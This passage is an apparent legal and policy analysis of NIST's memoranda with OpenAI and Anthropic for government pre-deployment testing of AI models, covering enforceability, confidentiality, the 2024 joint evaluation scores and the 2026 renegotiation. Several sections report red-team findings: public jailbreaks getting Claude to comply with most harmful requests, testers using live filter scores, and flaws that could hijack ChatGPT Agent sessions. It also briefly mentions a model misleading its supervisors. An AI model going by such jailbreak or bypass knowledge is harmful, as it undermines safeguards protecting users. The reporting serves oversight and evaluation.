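The 2024 memoranda are probably not legally binding, mainly because memoranda of understanding are not usually meant to be enforceable. Their secrecy does not settle the question, since a contract can bind its parties even if nobody else has read it. Press reports add little. Jackson called the memoranda "non-legally binding agreements", but apparently to explain the term to readers, and she quoted no clause or official on the point. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) called them "deals". NIST did not mention legal force in its announcement. Contract law and NIST's other agreements make the conclusion likely but cannot prove it.

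### What makes a government agreement enforceable

A company that wants to enforce a contract against the US government usually has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, whose decisions go on appeal to the Federal Circuit. In the Federal Circuit's *McLeod Group, LLC v. United States* (2020), the judges listed what such a contract requires:

- both sides intended to make a contract
- each side gave or promised something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration
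- one side made a clear offer and the other accepted it
- the government's representative had actual authority to bind it.

The promises must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them and what remedy to order.

A memorandum of understanding can be a binding contract despite its title. In the Federal Circuit's *Total Medical Management, Inc. v. the United States* (1997), a company had signed three such memoranda with an Army hospital at Fort Knox, under which it treated soldiers' families at a discount and the hospital provided free space and support staff. When the company sued over its rates of pay, the government argued that the memoranda were not contracts. The judges disagreed, because each side had promised something specific and officials with the necessary authority had approved the texts. The company still lost its award of about $57,000, because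 the rates it claimed conflicted with federal regulations, which made the contracts void.

McLeod Group, a consulting firm, had an agreement with the Department of Homeland Security that set out how the department could order its services. The department placed seven orders, and the firm later sued, complaining among other things that it should have received more. Nobody disputed that each order was a contract, but the Federal Circuit held that the overall agreement was not, because the department did not have to order anything. The agreement also included the words "not a contract", and the firm's duty to attend a kickoff meeting was too slight to change the result. The decision is nonprecedential, so later courts need not follow it, but it relied on an earlier ruling that is precedent.

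As NIST described them, the 2024 memoranda resemble the consulting case more than the hospital case. NIST announced only a "framework" for access, without dates or details, and a plan to provide feedback, so a judge would struggle to say what a company had to deliver, or when. NIST's authority is a smaller obstacle, because it has statutory powers to do research with outside organisations, although it did not say who had signed.

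If the unpublished texts contain a schedule, a defined form of access and a promise of tests in return, and no disclaimer, a court might treat them as contracts despite their title. The consulting case also suggests that an arrangement can be partly binding. A company that agreed in writing to lend the institute a particular test version for three weeks, on set conditions, might have to honour that agreement but remain free to offer nothing the next time.

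### How NIST writes its other agreements

An archived copy of NIST's *Model Agreements* page has templates for research partnerships, data transfers and nondisclosure, but none for a memorandum of understanding. NIST did write a standard memorandum for outside members of a semiconductor measurement program, the *Memorandum of Understanding in support of the CHIPS Metrology Community*. It is a "statement of intent" that creates no "legally binding duties or obligations", and it makes NIST's participation depend on available funds. NIST may have used similar wording in the 2024 memoranda. But the semiconductor program consists largely of meetings, talks and shared advice, so the 2024 memoranda may resemble the standard one only in part.

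NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement* is a closer match in subject. Under ARIA, a research program run by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, people try out companies' chatbots on everyday tasks such as planning meals. The company gives NIST the software and credentials to connect to the chatbot, which stays on the company's servers.

| Term | ARIA agreement | CHIPS memorandum |
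|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | NIST's general powers and its AI powers (15 U.S.C. 272 and 278h-1) | NIST's general powers and provisions of the CHIPS Act |
| Confidentiality | NIST may use the company's software and credentials only for the project, and must delete them within 60 days of its end, apart from one copy for its records | The parties do not intend to exchange confidential information |
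| Intellectual property | NIST keeps the rights to its employees' inventions | The parties transfer no property |
| Publication | NIST may publish anonymized outputs, results and its own analysis | Members may publicize the program factually |
| Liability | Federal law governs claims, and lawsuits go to federal district courts | No binding duties; unresolved disputes go to senior officials |
| Termination | 30 days' notice from either side, or expiry on 1 February 2027 | 30 days' notice from either side, or expiry after two years |

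NIST's announcement of the 2024 memoranda addressed none of these six points. The ARIA agreement shows that NIST knew how to settle them in six pages, including the forms and appendices. Under that agreement, a company that dislikes its early results can withdraw on a month's notice, but NIST has secured in advance the right to keep using the answers the chatbot has already given.

NIST also wrote three times in the agreement for its ARIA tests that it would not test systems for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. Companies had to promise not to imply that the government endorsed their products, so they cannot present a good score, which is a research result, as official approval.

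Pre-deployment evaluation fits awkwardly with that exclusion, because a government test shortly before a launch looks like oversight even if the tester cannot stop the launch. NIST described the work under the memoranda as "exploratory research" and calls ARIA an "exploratory research activity", so the memoranda may have a similar exclusion. That would suit both an agency that does not want to become a regulator and a developer that does not want a poor result to count officially against its product.

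The more formal option was a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a contract that federal laboratories may sign with companies under 15 U.S.C. 3710a. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its partner. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), the agency's ordinary template, cites that statute and leaves the details of the work to an attached research plan. Under the statute, the partner can also choose an exclusive license to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement, in a field of use negotiated in advance.

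NIST (2023) said it would ask organisations that joined the institute's research consortium to sign a CRADA, a formal research contract, and it still requires one for the group, now called the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The leading developers therefore needed a CRADA to join working groups on testing methods. Access to their unreleased models is far more sensitive, but the only agreements NIST announced for it were memoranda.

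Courts do enforce CRADAs. Spectrum Sciences and Software spent its own money improving a conveyor that the Air Force used to assemble bombs, then signed a CRADA in October 2000 to develop the improvements further. In *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had repeatedly broken the agreement by releasing the company's proprietary information to unauthorized recipients. The damages came to more than $1.2 million, according to Law360's *Spectrum Wins $1.2M From Air Force Over Info Release*.

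But a company can prove a breach and still recover no damages. D'Andrea Brothers sued over a CRADA and a license for food trademarks, alleging that the military had publicly disparaged it. The government argued that the court could not award damages over an agreement under which no money changed hands. The court rejected that argument in 2010 (Crowell & Moring, *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA*, 2010). At trial, the judge found that the government had breached its duty of good faith but awarded no damages, because the company would have lost the money anyway (Court of Federal Claims, *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. The United States*, 2013).

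Contract damages are most useful to a party that can show a financial loss. A developer might be able to show one if its secrets leaked, but the institute probably could not if a developer withheld a model.

### How the law protects company secrets

A developer's lawyers would be unlikely to let it share an unreleased model with a federal agency on a statement of intent alone. The memoranda may contain a binding confidentiality clause, which businesses often include in agreements that otherwise have no legal force. The parties may instead have signed a separate document, such as NIST's standard *Non-Disclosure Agreement for Receipt of Proprietary Information*. In that form, the agency names the employees who will receive the information and promises not to show it to colleagues who have no need to review it. It is not publicly known whether the institute signed one with either company.

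Two statutes protect the companies regardless of what they signed. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and similar business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorizes it. Offenders face a fine or up to a year in prison, and lose their jobs. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the Act does not let a company sue for damages, but a company can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information unlawfully. The institute planned to work with British officials on feedback, but they are not US employees, so sharing a company's secrets with them presumably required separate terms.

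Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Details of an unreleased model would normally meet that test.

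The institute's own findings are less protected from disclosure. If a company sends the institute a model and a description of its safeguards, and government staff find that the model can complete 14 of 20 hacking tasks, the exemption covers the description. It may not cover the score, because courts have generally held that the exemption does not cover information the government generates itself, unless its release would reveal what the company supplied. The institute might withhold the score on other grounds, for example because it was classified or appeared only in a draft.

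A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) would have closed much of this gap in confidentiality, because the statute lets a laboratory keep commercially sensitive results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. A developer worried about embarrassing test results therefore had some reason to prefer a binding contract.

These protections do not prevent an official from reporting a serious danger. NIST noted in the ARIA agreement that the agreement's terms do not affect employees' legal rights to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing or a specific danger to public safety to an inspector general. Those rights come from statute and would also apply to the institute's staff.

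### If either side stopped cooperating

If a company launches a new flagship model and the institute learns about it from the news, the institute's staff can still test the public version, but only as any other customer would.

If a company released a model without giving the institute early access, the institute could complain to the company's executives, who might answer that the model was only a minor update. If the government sued, it would have to persuade a judge that the memorandum was a contract and that "major new models" included this one. It would also have to ask for a useful remedy. A court could not easily measure the government's loss in money, and an order to provide access before release would be useless after the release. The institute could end the partnership, but it would then lose access to the company's next models.

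Making the same vague promise legally binding would have solved only part of this problem. To be effective, the promise would also have needed a definition of the models covered, a minimum notice period, and either a fixed payment for each missed test or a right to seek a court order before launch. Until January 2025, Executive Order 14110 might still have required a developer that skipped the institute's tests to report its own test results, but that duty did not depend on the memoranda.

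A company would have even less to enforce if the government stopped testing. It would lose feedback and help from government specialists, but it could release its model on schedule. If it had delayed a launch to wait for the institute, it would probably have to bear the cost itself. The institute had little money and few staff, so it had good reason not to firmly promise to test every model it received.

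The public would have no remedy in either case, because it is not a party to the memoranda. An agency generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review before it repeals a regulation. But it can end a voluntary testing program by moving the staff to other work, and outsiders might notice only that the reports had stopped.

### Pressures outside contract law

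Both companies kept working with the institute, although a court probably could not have forced them to. They did so partly because they wanted the government expertise it offered. They also had reasons to fear the consequences of leaving.

The risk of damage to their reputations was one thing that held the companies to the memoranda. After Altman's and Clark's public statements about testing, journalists could easily have reported an open refusal to cooperate. But concern for reputation does little to secure good access, because a company that provided very little could still say that it took part. Only the institute would know how poor the access had been, and it might not complain for fear of losing access to the next model.

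Federal business gave the companies another reason to stay on good terms with the government. By 2026 the US military had contracts with Anthropic and its main competitors. But NIST does not choose the military's suppliers, and its 2024 announcement did not link testing to federal purchases, so any pressure was indirect. That pressure may also weaken as sales grow, because an agency that relies on a company's models is less free to punish the company.

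The companies may also have hoped that voluntary testing would make stricter laws seem unnecessary. Reuters reported the agreements alongside the regulatory scrutiny the companies faced and the coming vote on a California bill, and Jackson contrasted the bill's penalties with the voluntary memoranda. The bill cannot be the whole explanation, because both companies kept cooperating after Governor Newsom vetoed it, and Anthropic had leaned toward supporting it. But other legislation remained possible, and a company that had just broken a voluntary arrangement would have found it harder to argue against a compulsory one.

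Congress can apply pressure without passing a law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm's advice to clients after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, predicts hearings, document requests and subpoenas. The firm expects lawmakers to examine how companies test models before release, and thinks they may also ask about the capacity and independence of the institute, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A committee with subpoena power could demand the memoranda and the emails showing when each company offered its models. Developers could not have counted on such an inquiry in 2024, but the possibility gives them a reason to keep a record of cooperation that they can defend.

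A company's public statements might also create legal duties that the memoranda do not. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice is general, and applying it to the 2024 memoranda is an inference.

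Such a case would depend on the company's exact words. If a developer told customers that the US government tests every major model before release, but the institute had never received the latest one, that would be a false statement of fact about a product, and a regulator could argue that it influenced buyers. Altman's August 2024 post would be much harder to challenge as deceptive, because the agreement he welcomed did exist. A regulator would probably need evidence that OpenAI did not intend to provide the models or that Altman had misdescribed the terms, and it would need the agreement's text to show the latter.

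## Testing under the memoranda, November 2024 to the end of 2025

OpenAI first gave the American and British institutes a model within two weeks of the announcement. When it released o1-preview, its first model with hidden reasoning steps, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had given both institutes early access to a research version. It called this a first step toward a process for testing later models, but did not say how long the access lasted. The institutes do not appear to have published any findings from that access.

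Two detailed government reports came out before the end of 2024. In 2025, almost everything the public learned about testing under the memoranda came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The two joint evaluations

The institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December as the full successor to o1-preview. Each institute ran its own tests and consulted the other on methods and interpretation. The institutes gave each company their initial findings before the model's release. The Claude evaluation covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 evaluation covered the same areas except safeguards.

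According to the technical report on Claude by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran a trial set of tasks and reviewed the results by hand for signs that a fault in their own setup had lowered the model's performance. They corrected what they found and then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent. A program sent it the task and a list of software tools, the model proposed a command, and the program ran that command on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This continued until the model finished or reached a limit.

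The institutes used five main sets of tasks:

- Cybench, which the US institute ran, consists of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions. The model has to find a hidden piece of text, and it had ten attempts at each challenge.
- The British institute's own cyber set had 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which experts graded by difficulty. The "technical non-expert" level suits someone like a software engineer with little security knowledge, and the "apprentice" level someone with one to three years in the profession.
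- LAB-Bench, which the US institute ran, tests practical biology with multiple-choice questions. The institute used five of its eight categories, with 1,166 questions in all.
- In MLAgentBench, also on the American side, an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% matches the best human result.
- A second British set covered software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, with tasks that would take a human expert anywhere from a few minutes to several hours.

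For comparison, the institutes used OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although they did not run every test on every model. They added the upgraded Claude for the December evaluation. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported the o1 results in a second technical report. The table gives the main scores from both reports, with one standard error where the institutes gave it as a number.

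| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45% ± 8.0 | 35% ± 7.6 |
| Cybench, average over single attempts | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| British cyber set, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British cyber set, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
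| MLAgentBench | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Two of these figures conflict with the summaries in the same reports. The Claude report's summary gives 48% for the best comparison model on MLAgentBench, but its detailed results give 46.2%. The o1 report's summary gives 46% for o1 at the apprentice level, but its detailed results and NIST's web page both give 36%.

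### What the scores could show

Most of the gaps between models were too small to mean much, even in 2024. On Cybench, the upgraded Claude solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. On the British apprentice-level tasks, the rise from 29% to 36% came from solving one more task out of 14.

The standard error mainly shows how much a score might have changed if the testers had drawn a different sample of tasks. It does not cover the agent's design, which can also affect the score. The second test of the upgraded Claude, in December, gives some idea of the total uncertainty. Its MLAgentBench average fell from 57% to 49%, after the US institute changed the number and length of attempts, while its apprentice-level score rose from 36% to 46%. The public version that the institutes tested in December may have differed slightly from the pre-release version, but these shifts of eight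 and ten points are as large as many of the gaps between different models in the table.

The most convincing difference was o1's ten-point lead on Cybench. All the models attempted the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any comparison model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. The size of the lead alone would be weaker evidence, since it is less than the combined standard error of the two scores, which would be about 11 points if the errors were independent. NIST's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, described o1 as largely on par with the earlier models except in cryptography.

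The lower o1 scores probably reflect the version OpenAI supplied as well as the model's ability. That version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff ran the full set of tests, found that faults remained, adjusted their software and ran all the tests again. The early o1 succeeded 24% of the time on a group of British tasks that require a model to cope with unreliable tools, compared with 73% for o1-preview. A finished successor is unlikely to have done so much worse. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests, and made no claims about other versions.

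In biology, the upgraded Claude scored well below PhD-level experts on laboratory protocols, molecular cloning and scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables, and it slightly beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialized software. The early o1 appeared weaker than the experts in all of these categories except tables, though it reached their level on cloning when the testers took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts.

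The multiple-choice format may have inflated both models' scores. When the US institute rewrote some of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce the answer itself, o1's scores generally fell, although many of its wrong answers were off by only one. The questions covered ordinary laboratory work, not biological weapons, and US staff wrote that they remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real risks. The British institute also tested biology but withheld its findings on both models.

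The safeguards results were less ambiguous. The US institute found that, when it used publicly known jailbreaks, Claude complied with most of the harmful requests in every category tested. The British institute found that weaknesses known from the June version persisted in the upgrade, and judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined user. Both noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* specifies that the US tests covered the safeguards built into the model, and adds that developers may have other ways of preventing misuse.

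The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw significant shortcomings in both biology and safeguards. Its commentary, *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, called the resulting questions about AI safety "alarming". That is fair for the safeguards results but overstated for biology, where the model mostly did worse than human experts and the test contained no weapons questions.

The institutes asked readers not to treat either report as a judgment on whether a model was safe or fit for release. The tests covered a narrow range of abilities and cost far less than having people do the tasks. Users with more time would probably find better ways to use the models and, in Claude's case, to get around the safeguards. The British set of cyber tasks also had few above apprentice level and none at the level of state hackers, so it could not have measured an exceptionally capable model well.

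### Access and timing in late 2024

NIST published the Claude report on 19 November 2024, 28 days after Anthropic released the model on 22 October. (One line of the technical report dates the release to 10 October, but its opening page and NIST's summary both use the later date.) The o1 report appeared on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model.

The institutes therefore tested both models before release but informed the public only afterward. For four weeks, Anthropic's customers could use the upgraded Claude without knowing that two governments had found its safeguards easy to get around. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), available on launch day, stated that both institutes had tested a version of the model, but it did not give their results. The reports came too late to help anyone decide at launch whether to use the models, although a delay of two to four weeks is not long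 for a technical report and there are good reasons not to publicize a weakness immediately.

The institutes did not say how many days of access they had, only that each test took place during a "limited period". If their access to Claude began after NIST announced the memoranda, it lasted no more than 54 days. It was probably much shorter, since the institutes also had to deliver their initial findings before the launch.

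The form of access is only partly clear. The institutes tested Claude's safeguards, so the version they used must have had working ones. The version of o1 lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, so the institutes could not have used it to test the final safeguards. The published results do not show that they had both versions needed for a full assessment of either model. The institutes did not report holding the weights, and their method of sending prompts and receiving proposed commands would have worked with a model on the company's own servers.

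Other agencies took part sooner than NIST's August announcement might have suggested. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's attempts at the hacking challenges and commented on how realistic the tasks were. Staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. OpenAI's arrangement with the US institute therefore allowed at least some sharing within the government by December 2024.

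In the Claude report, the two institutes also wrote that they planned more extensive tests after release "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies". This supports NIST's statement that the memoranda covered models already released, though it does not show what extra access the institutes would get.

The institutes did not always need an agreement to test a model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had signed neither memorandum, but it had already published the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. According to NIST, the main purpose was for the three institutes to learn how to test a model together.

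### What the companies reported in 2025

Testing continued after the change of administration in January 2025. In April, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that the US institute had received early versions of both models, and the versions OpenAI intended to launch, for cyber and biology tests. The British institute also received them, to test a wider range of abilities and an early version of the safeguards. The same part of the card summarizes the findings of three private evaluators, including how many easy and hard challenges the models solved for one of them, but gives no results from either government.

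OpenAI described some of its terms for outside testers that summer, when it answered questions from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) names the US institute among the testers of o3. It records that:

- the longest continuous access for any outside tester was more than two weeks, the option below "more than three weeks"
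- the available versions ranged from one with the ordinary filters to a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests
- testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, but OpenAI still set a cap
- OpenAI could agree not to store a tester's questions and the model's answers, where this was technically possible
- findings from before a release were under a nondisclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval before publication.

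These answers describe the testers as a group, so they do not show how much access the US institute received. The two-week figure may well refer to METR, whose work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days according to the system card. But if OpenAI answered correctly, the institute had no more than about three weeks of continuous access to o3 before release.

The publication rule matters more because, if it applied to the institute, OpenAI could have prevented a government report on its model's pre-release tests. OpenAI said in the survey that it had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, but that testers could publish freely on tests they ran independently on a released model. As a government agency, the institute might have negotiated different terms, or it may have decided not to publish, so its silence about o3 does not prove that OpenAI withheld approval.

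On 12 September 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with the US and British institutes, which by then had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) distinguished between the two institutes, while Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mostly treated them together.

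| | OpenAI and the US institute | OpenAI and the British institute | Anthropic and both institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased systems | Early access to ChatGPT Agent | Prototypes of safeguards | Prototypes of safeguards |
| Versions without safeguards | Not mentioned | Yes, with certain guardrails removed | Yes, from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal documents | Not mentioned | Guidance on biological misuse and details of the safeguards | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses and detailed content rules |
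| View of the safeguards at work | Not mentioned | Written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | Live scores from the filters |
| Contact | Not described in detail | Roughly weekly meetings | Daily at critical times |

This was much deeper access than either 2024 report describes. A tester who can see a filter's score for each message knows at once whether a change has brought an attack closer to success, whereas an ordinary user sees only a refusal. The tester can therefore find weaknesses that an outsider would probably miss, which is useful to a developer who intends to fix them. But the number of weaknesses found this way is a poor guide to how easily a real attacker could succeed, a point OpenAI made about the British institute's work.

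The best-documented repair from the US partnership with OpenAI involved ChatGPT Agent, a product released in July 2025 that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI had seen the product before launch, which helped its staff understand how it worked, but they found the flaws by attacking the released version.

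The British institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May until the launch of GPT-5 in August, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. OpenAI also reported that the British institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger.

Anthropic wrote that each institute had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect and block attempts to get around its safeguards, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. It said the tests were part of its "respective agreements" with the institutes, a more explicit link to its memorandum than most other public statements make. The institutes found several kinds of weakness before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them directly,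 and one led it to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of similar problems. Anthropic did not specify which institute had found what, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the American institute.

The institutes endorsed these accounts but added little to them. On the day the accounts appeared, UK AISI said that this kind of work both informed governments about risks and helped developers improve their security. Thirteen days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. A government agency is unlikely to recommend an account it knows to be false, so the broad story is probably reliable. But none of the four statements gives scores for the safeguards before and after the changes.

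### Which models the public record covers

By the end of 2025, the US institute appears to have published full reports on new OpenAI or Anthropic models only for the two joint evaluations. For other releases, the public has only the company's account.

| Model or product | Release | Government report | Company's account of government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | None found on the early version | Both institutes had early access |
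| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Yes, after 28 days | Not needed to establish the test |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes, after 13 days | System card mentions tests by both institutes |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | None found | Both institutes had early access |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | None found | Both institutes tested the model and its safeguards before deployment |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | None found | US institute had early access and tested the released product; British institute tested safeguards |
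| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | None found | Both institutes tested its safeguards before deployment |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None found | British institute tested its safeguards; OpenAI's September post names no US test |

Anthropic disclosed the government testing of Opus 4 at launch. The opening of its *System Card* (2025) mentions only "government partners", but a later section on third-party assessments states that the American and British institutes tested the model before deployment.

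Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both released in early 2025, appear in neither the joint reports nor the companies' September accounts. The US institute may still have tested them, since the companies did not present those accounts as complete lists. It may also have tested models released later in the year, which the accounts could not have covered. By May 2026, NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, far more than the public can match to named models.

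### How well the memoranda worked

The memoranda led to much of the work that NIST had announced, although a court probably could not have enforced them. According to government or company statements, the US government had access to at least eight of the two companies' models and products before release, under two administrations. The institute also tested at least one product after release, gave both companies feedback and collaborated closely with its British counterpart.

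It is less certain that the memoranda caused the access. Anthropic had let the British institute test the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before NIST announced any agreement with the company, so it was already willing to show an unreleased model to a government. OpenAI had made its own public promises. The memoranda may have mattered mainly because they settled practical questions once instead of at every launch. OpenAI's early access for o1-preview, only 14 days after the announcement, fits that explanation, although preparations could have begun before the signing.

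The record also does not show whether the institute saw every "major new model", as the announcement might have led people to expect. Neither the companies nor the institute has published a list of the models that met the definition, with the dates on which the companies offered them.

The companies' accounts are evidence that testing could improve a product, but weaker evidence that it usually did. Both posts describe problems that the testers found and the company then addressed. A company has little reason to publicize a weakness it could not fix or a recommendation it rejected, and the institute did not publish its own list of findings. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent impressively quickly, but one quick repair does not show much about how the company handled other reports.

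No public evidence shows that either company delayed or canceled a release because of the institute's findings. Anthropic launched the upgraded Claude after receiving initial findings from tests in which both institutes got around the model's safeguards, and NIST did not say whether the company had changed anything first. The launch did not necessarily break Anthropic's memorandum, because NIST had announced only that the institute would give feedback, and such weaknesses were common across the industry at the time.

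The public learned less about the tests even as the testers' access improved. In 2024, outsiders could see that a difference of seven percentage points was due to one task, that the early o1 had trouble with its tools, and that the institutes had published two different scores for the same test. Outsiders could not check the September 2025 accounts because the companies described the repairs without publishing the measurements behind them.

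## Renegotiation and the new federal review, 2025 to December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the requirement that the largest developers report to the Commerce Department. NIST had said in 2024 that its evaluations would build on the order, but the memoranda could remain in effect without it because they depended on the companies' consent. Both companies continued to supply models.

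### A new name and a new purpose

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At the time, he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, then said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The center stayed inside NIST, which described it in slides that month as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025).

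The AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025, gave CAISI more work. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on the grant-advice site Granted AI, counts 17 tasks for the center in the plan. The post also reports a record $55 million for CAISI in 2026, but its own breakdown shows only $10 million for running the center, the same amount Congress had provided in 2024.

By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the center: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing a company's unreleased model could come under secure deployment, but NIST did not list it separately. The center nevertheless renegotiated the memoranda rather than letting them lapse.

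### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements between CAISI and three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It added that the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. NIST didn't say when they agreed the new terms, but it must have been after the plan came out in July 2025.

Axios called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails. The most likely cause is Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic had announced in April. Anthropic gave it to only about 40 organizations, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it, according to an Axios report cited by The Daily Signal.

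NIST published no text in 2026 either, so only its two announcements can be compared.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Purpose | Research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | National security testing, voluntary product improvements, and informing the government about AI capabilities and foreign competition |
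| Models | "Major new models", before and after release | "AI models" before release, with further assessment after deployment |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | The agreements support it |
| Reduced safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply such versions |
| Other evaluators | The British institute, for feedback | Staff from across the US government; the British institute is not mentioned |
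| Evaluations completed | None yet | More than 40 |

The change of purpose shows in the May announcement, where NIST did not use the word "safety" in the body text. The practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests, because the two joint evaluations of 2024 had already concentrated on cyberattacks and biology, which are national security subjects. The new wording gives the center less reason to spend time on other risks, such as a model that misleads the people supervising it.

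NIST also dropped the word "major". If the agreements dropped it too, a company could no longer withhold an upgraded model by calling it a minor release. But NIST wrote only that the agreements "enable" evaluation, so a company may still be free to choose which models it offers.

Classified testing is probably the most valuable addition. A government expert on cyberattacks may know secret methods that cannot be typed into a company's system. In 2024, NSA specialists had only commented on hacking tasks that others had set for o1, but in a classified environment they could write the tasks themselves. The model would have to be available in that environment, and NIST did not say whether companies hand over copies of the weights or connect a secured system of their own.

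The 40 evaluations average about two a month over the twenty months since the first announcement, a lot for such a small staff. But the total gives little idea of how often OpenAI and Anthropic supplied a model under the memoranda. NIST did not say whether two tests of one model count twice, or whether the total includes Chinese models that anyone can download and test without an agreement.

According to NIST, CAISI had signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit, by early June. A CRADA is a firmer type of contract than the memoranda of understanding that CAISI kept using with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST again did not say how much notice CAISI would get before a release, whether it could publish, or when the memoranda would end.

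The trade press reported that NIST later took the May announcement down. The evidence is consistent with that report but does not prove it. NIST's list of CAISI news on 4 June includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and the OpenMined contract but not the agreements with the three developers, and the same is true of a NIST news list of 27 June. An agency can leave an item off a list for other reasons, such as a missing tag. But the Congressional Research Service's July briefing on federal AI policy quoted the 2024 announcement and did not mention the one from May, which would be easier to explain if NIST had removed the May page. Removing the page would not end the agreements, but the public would lose the only official description of their current terms.

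### Executive Order 14409

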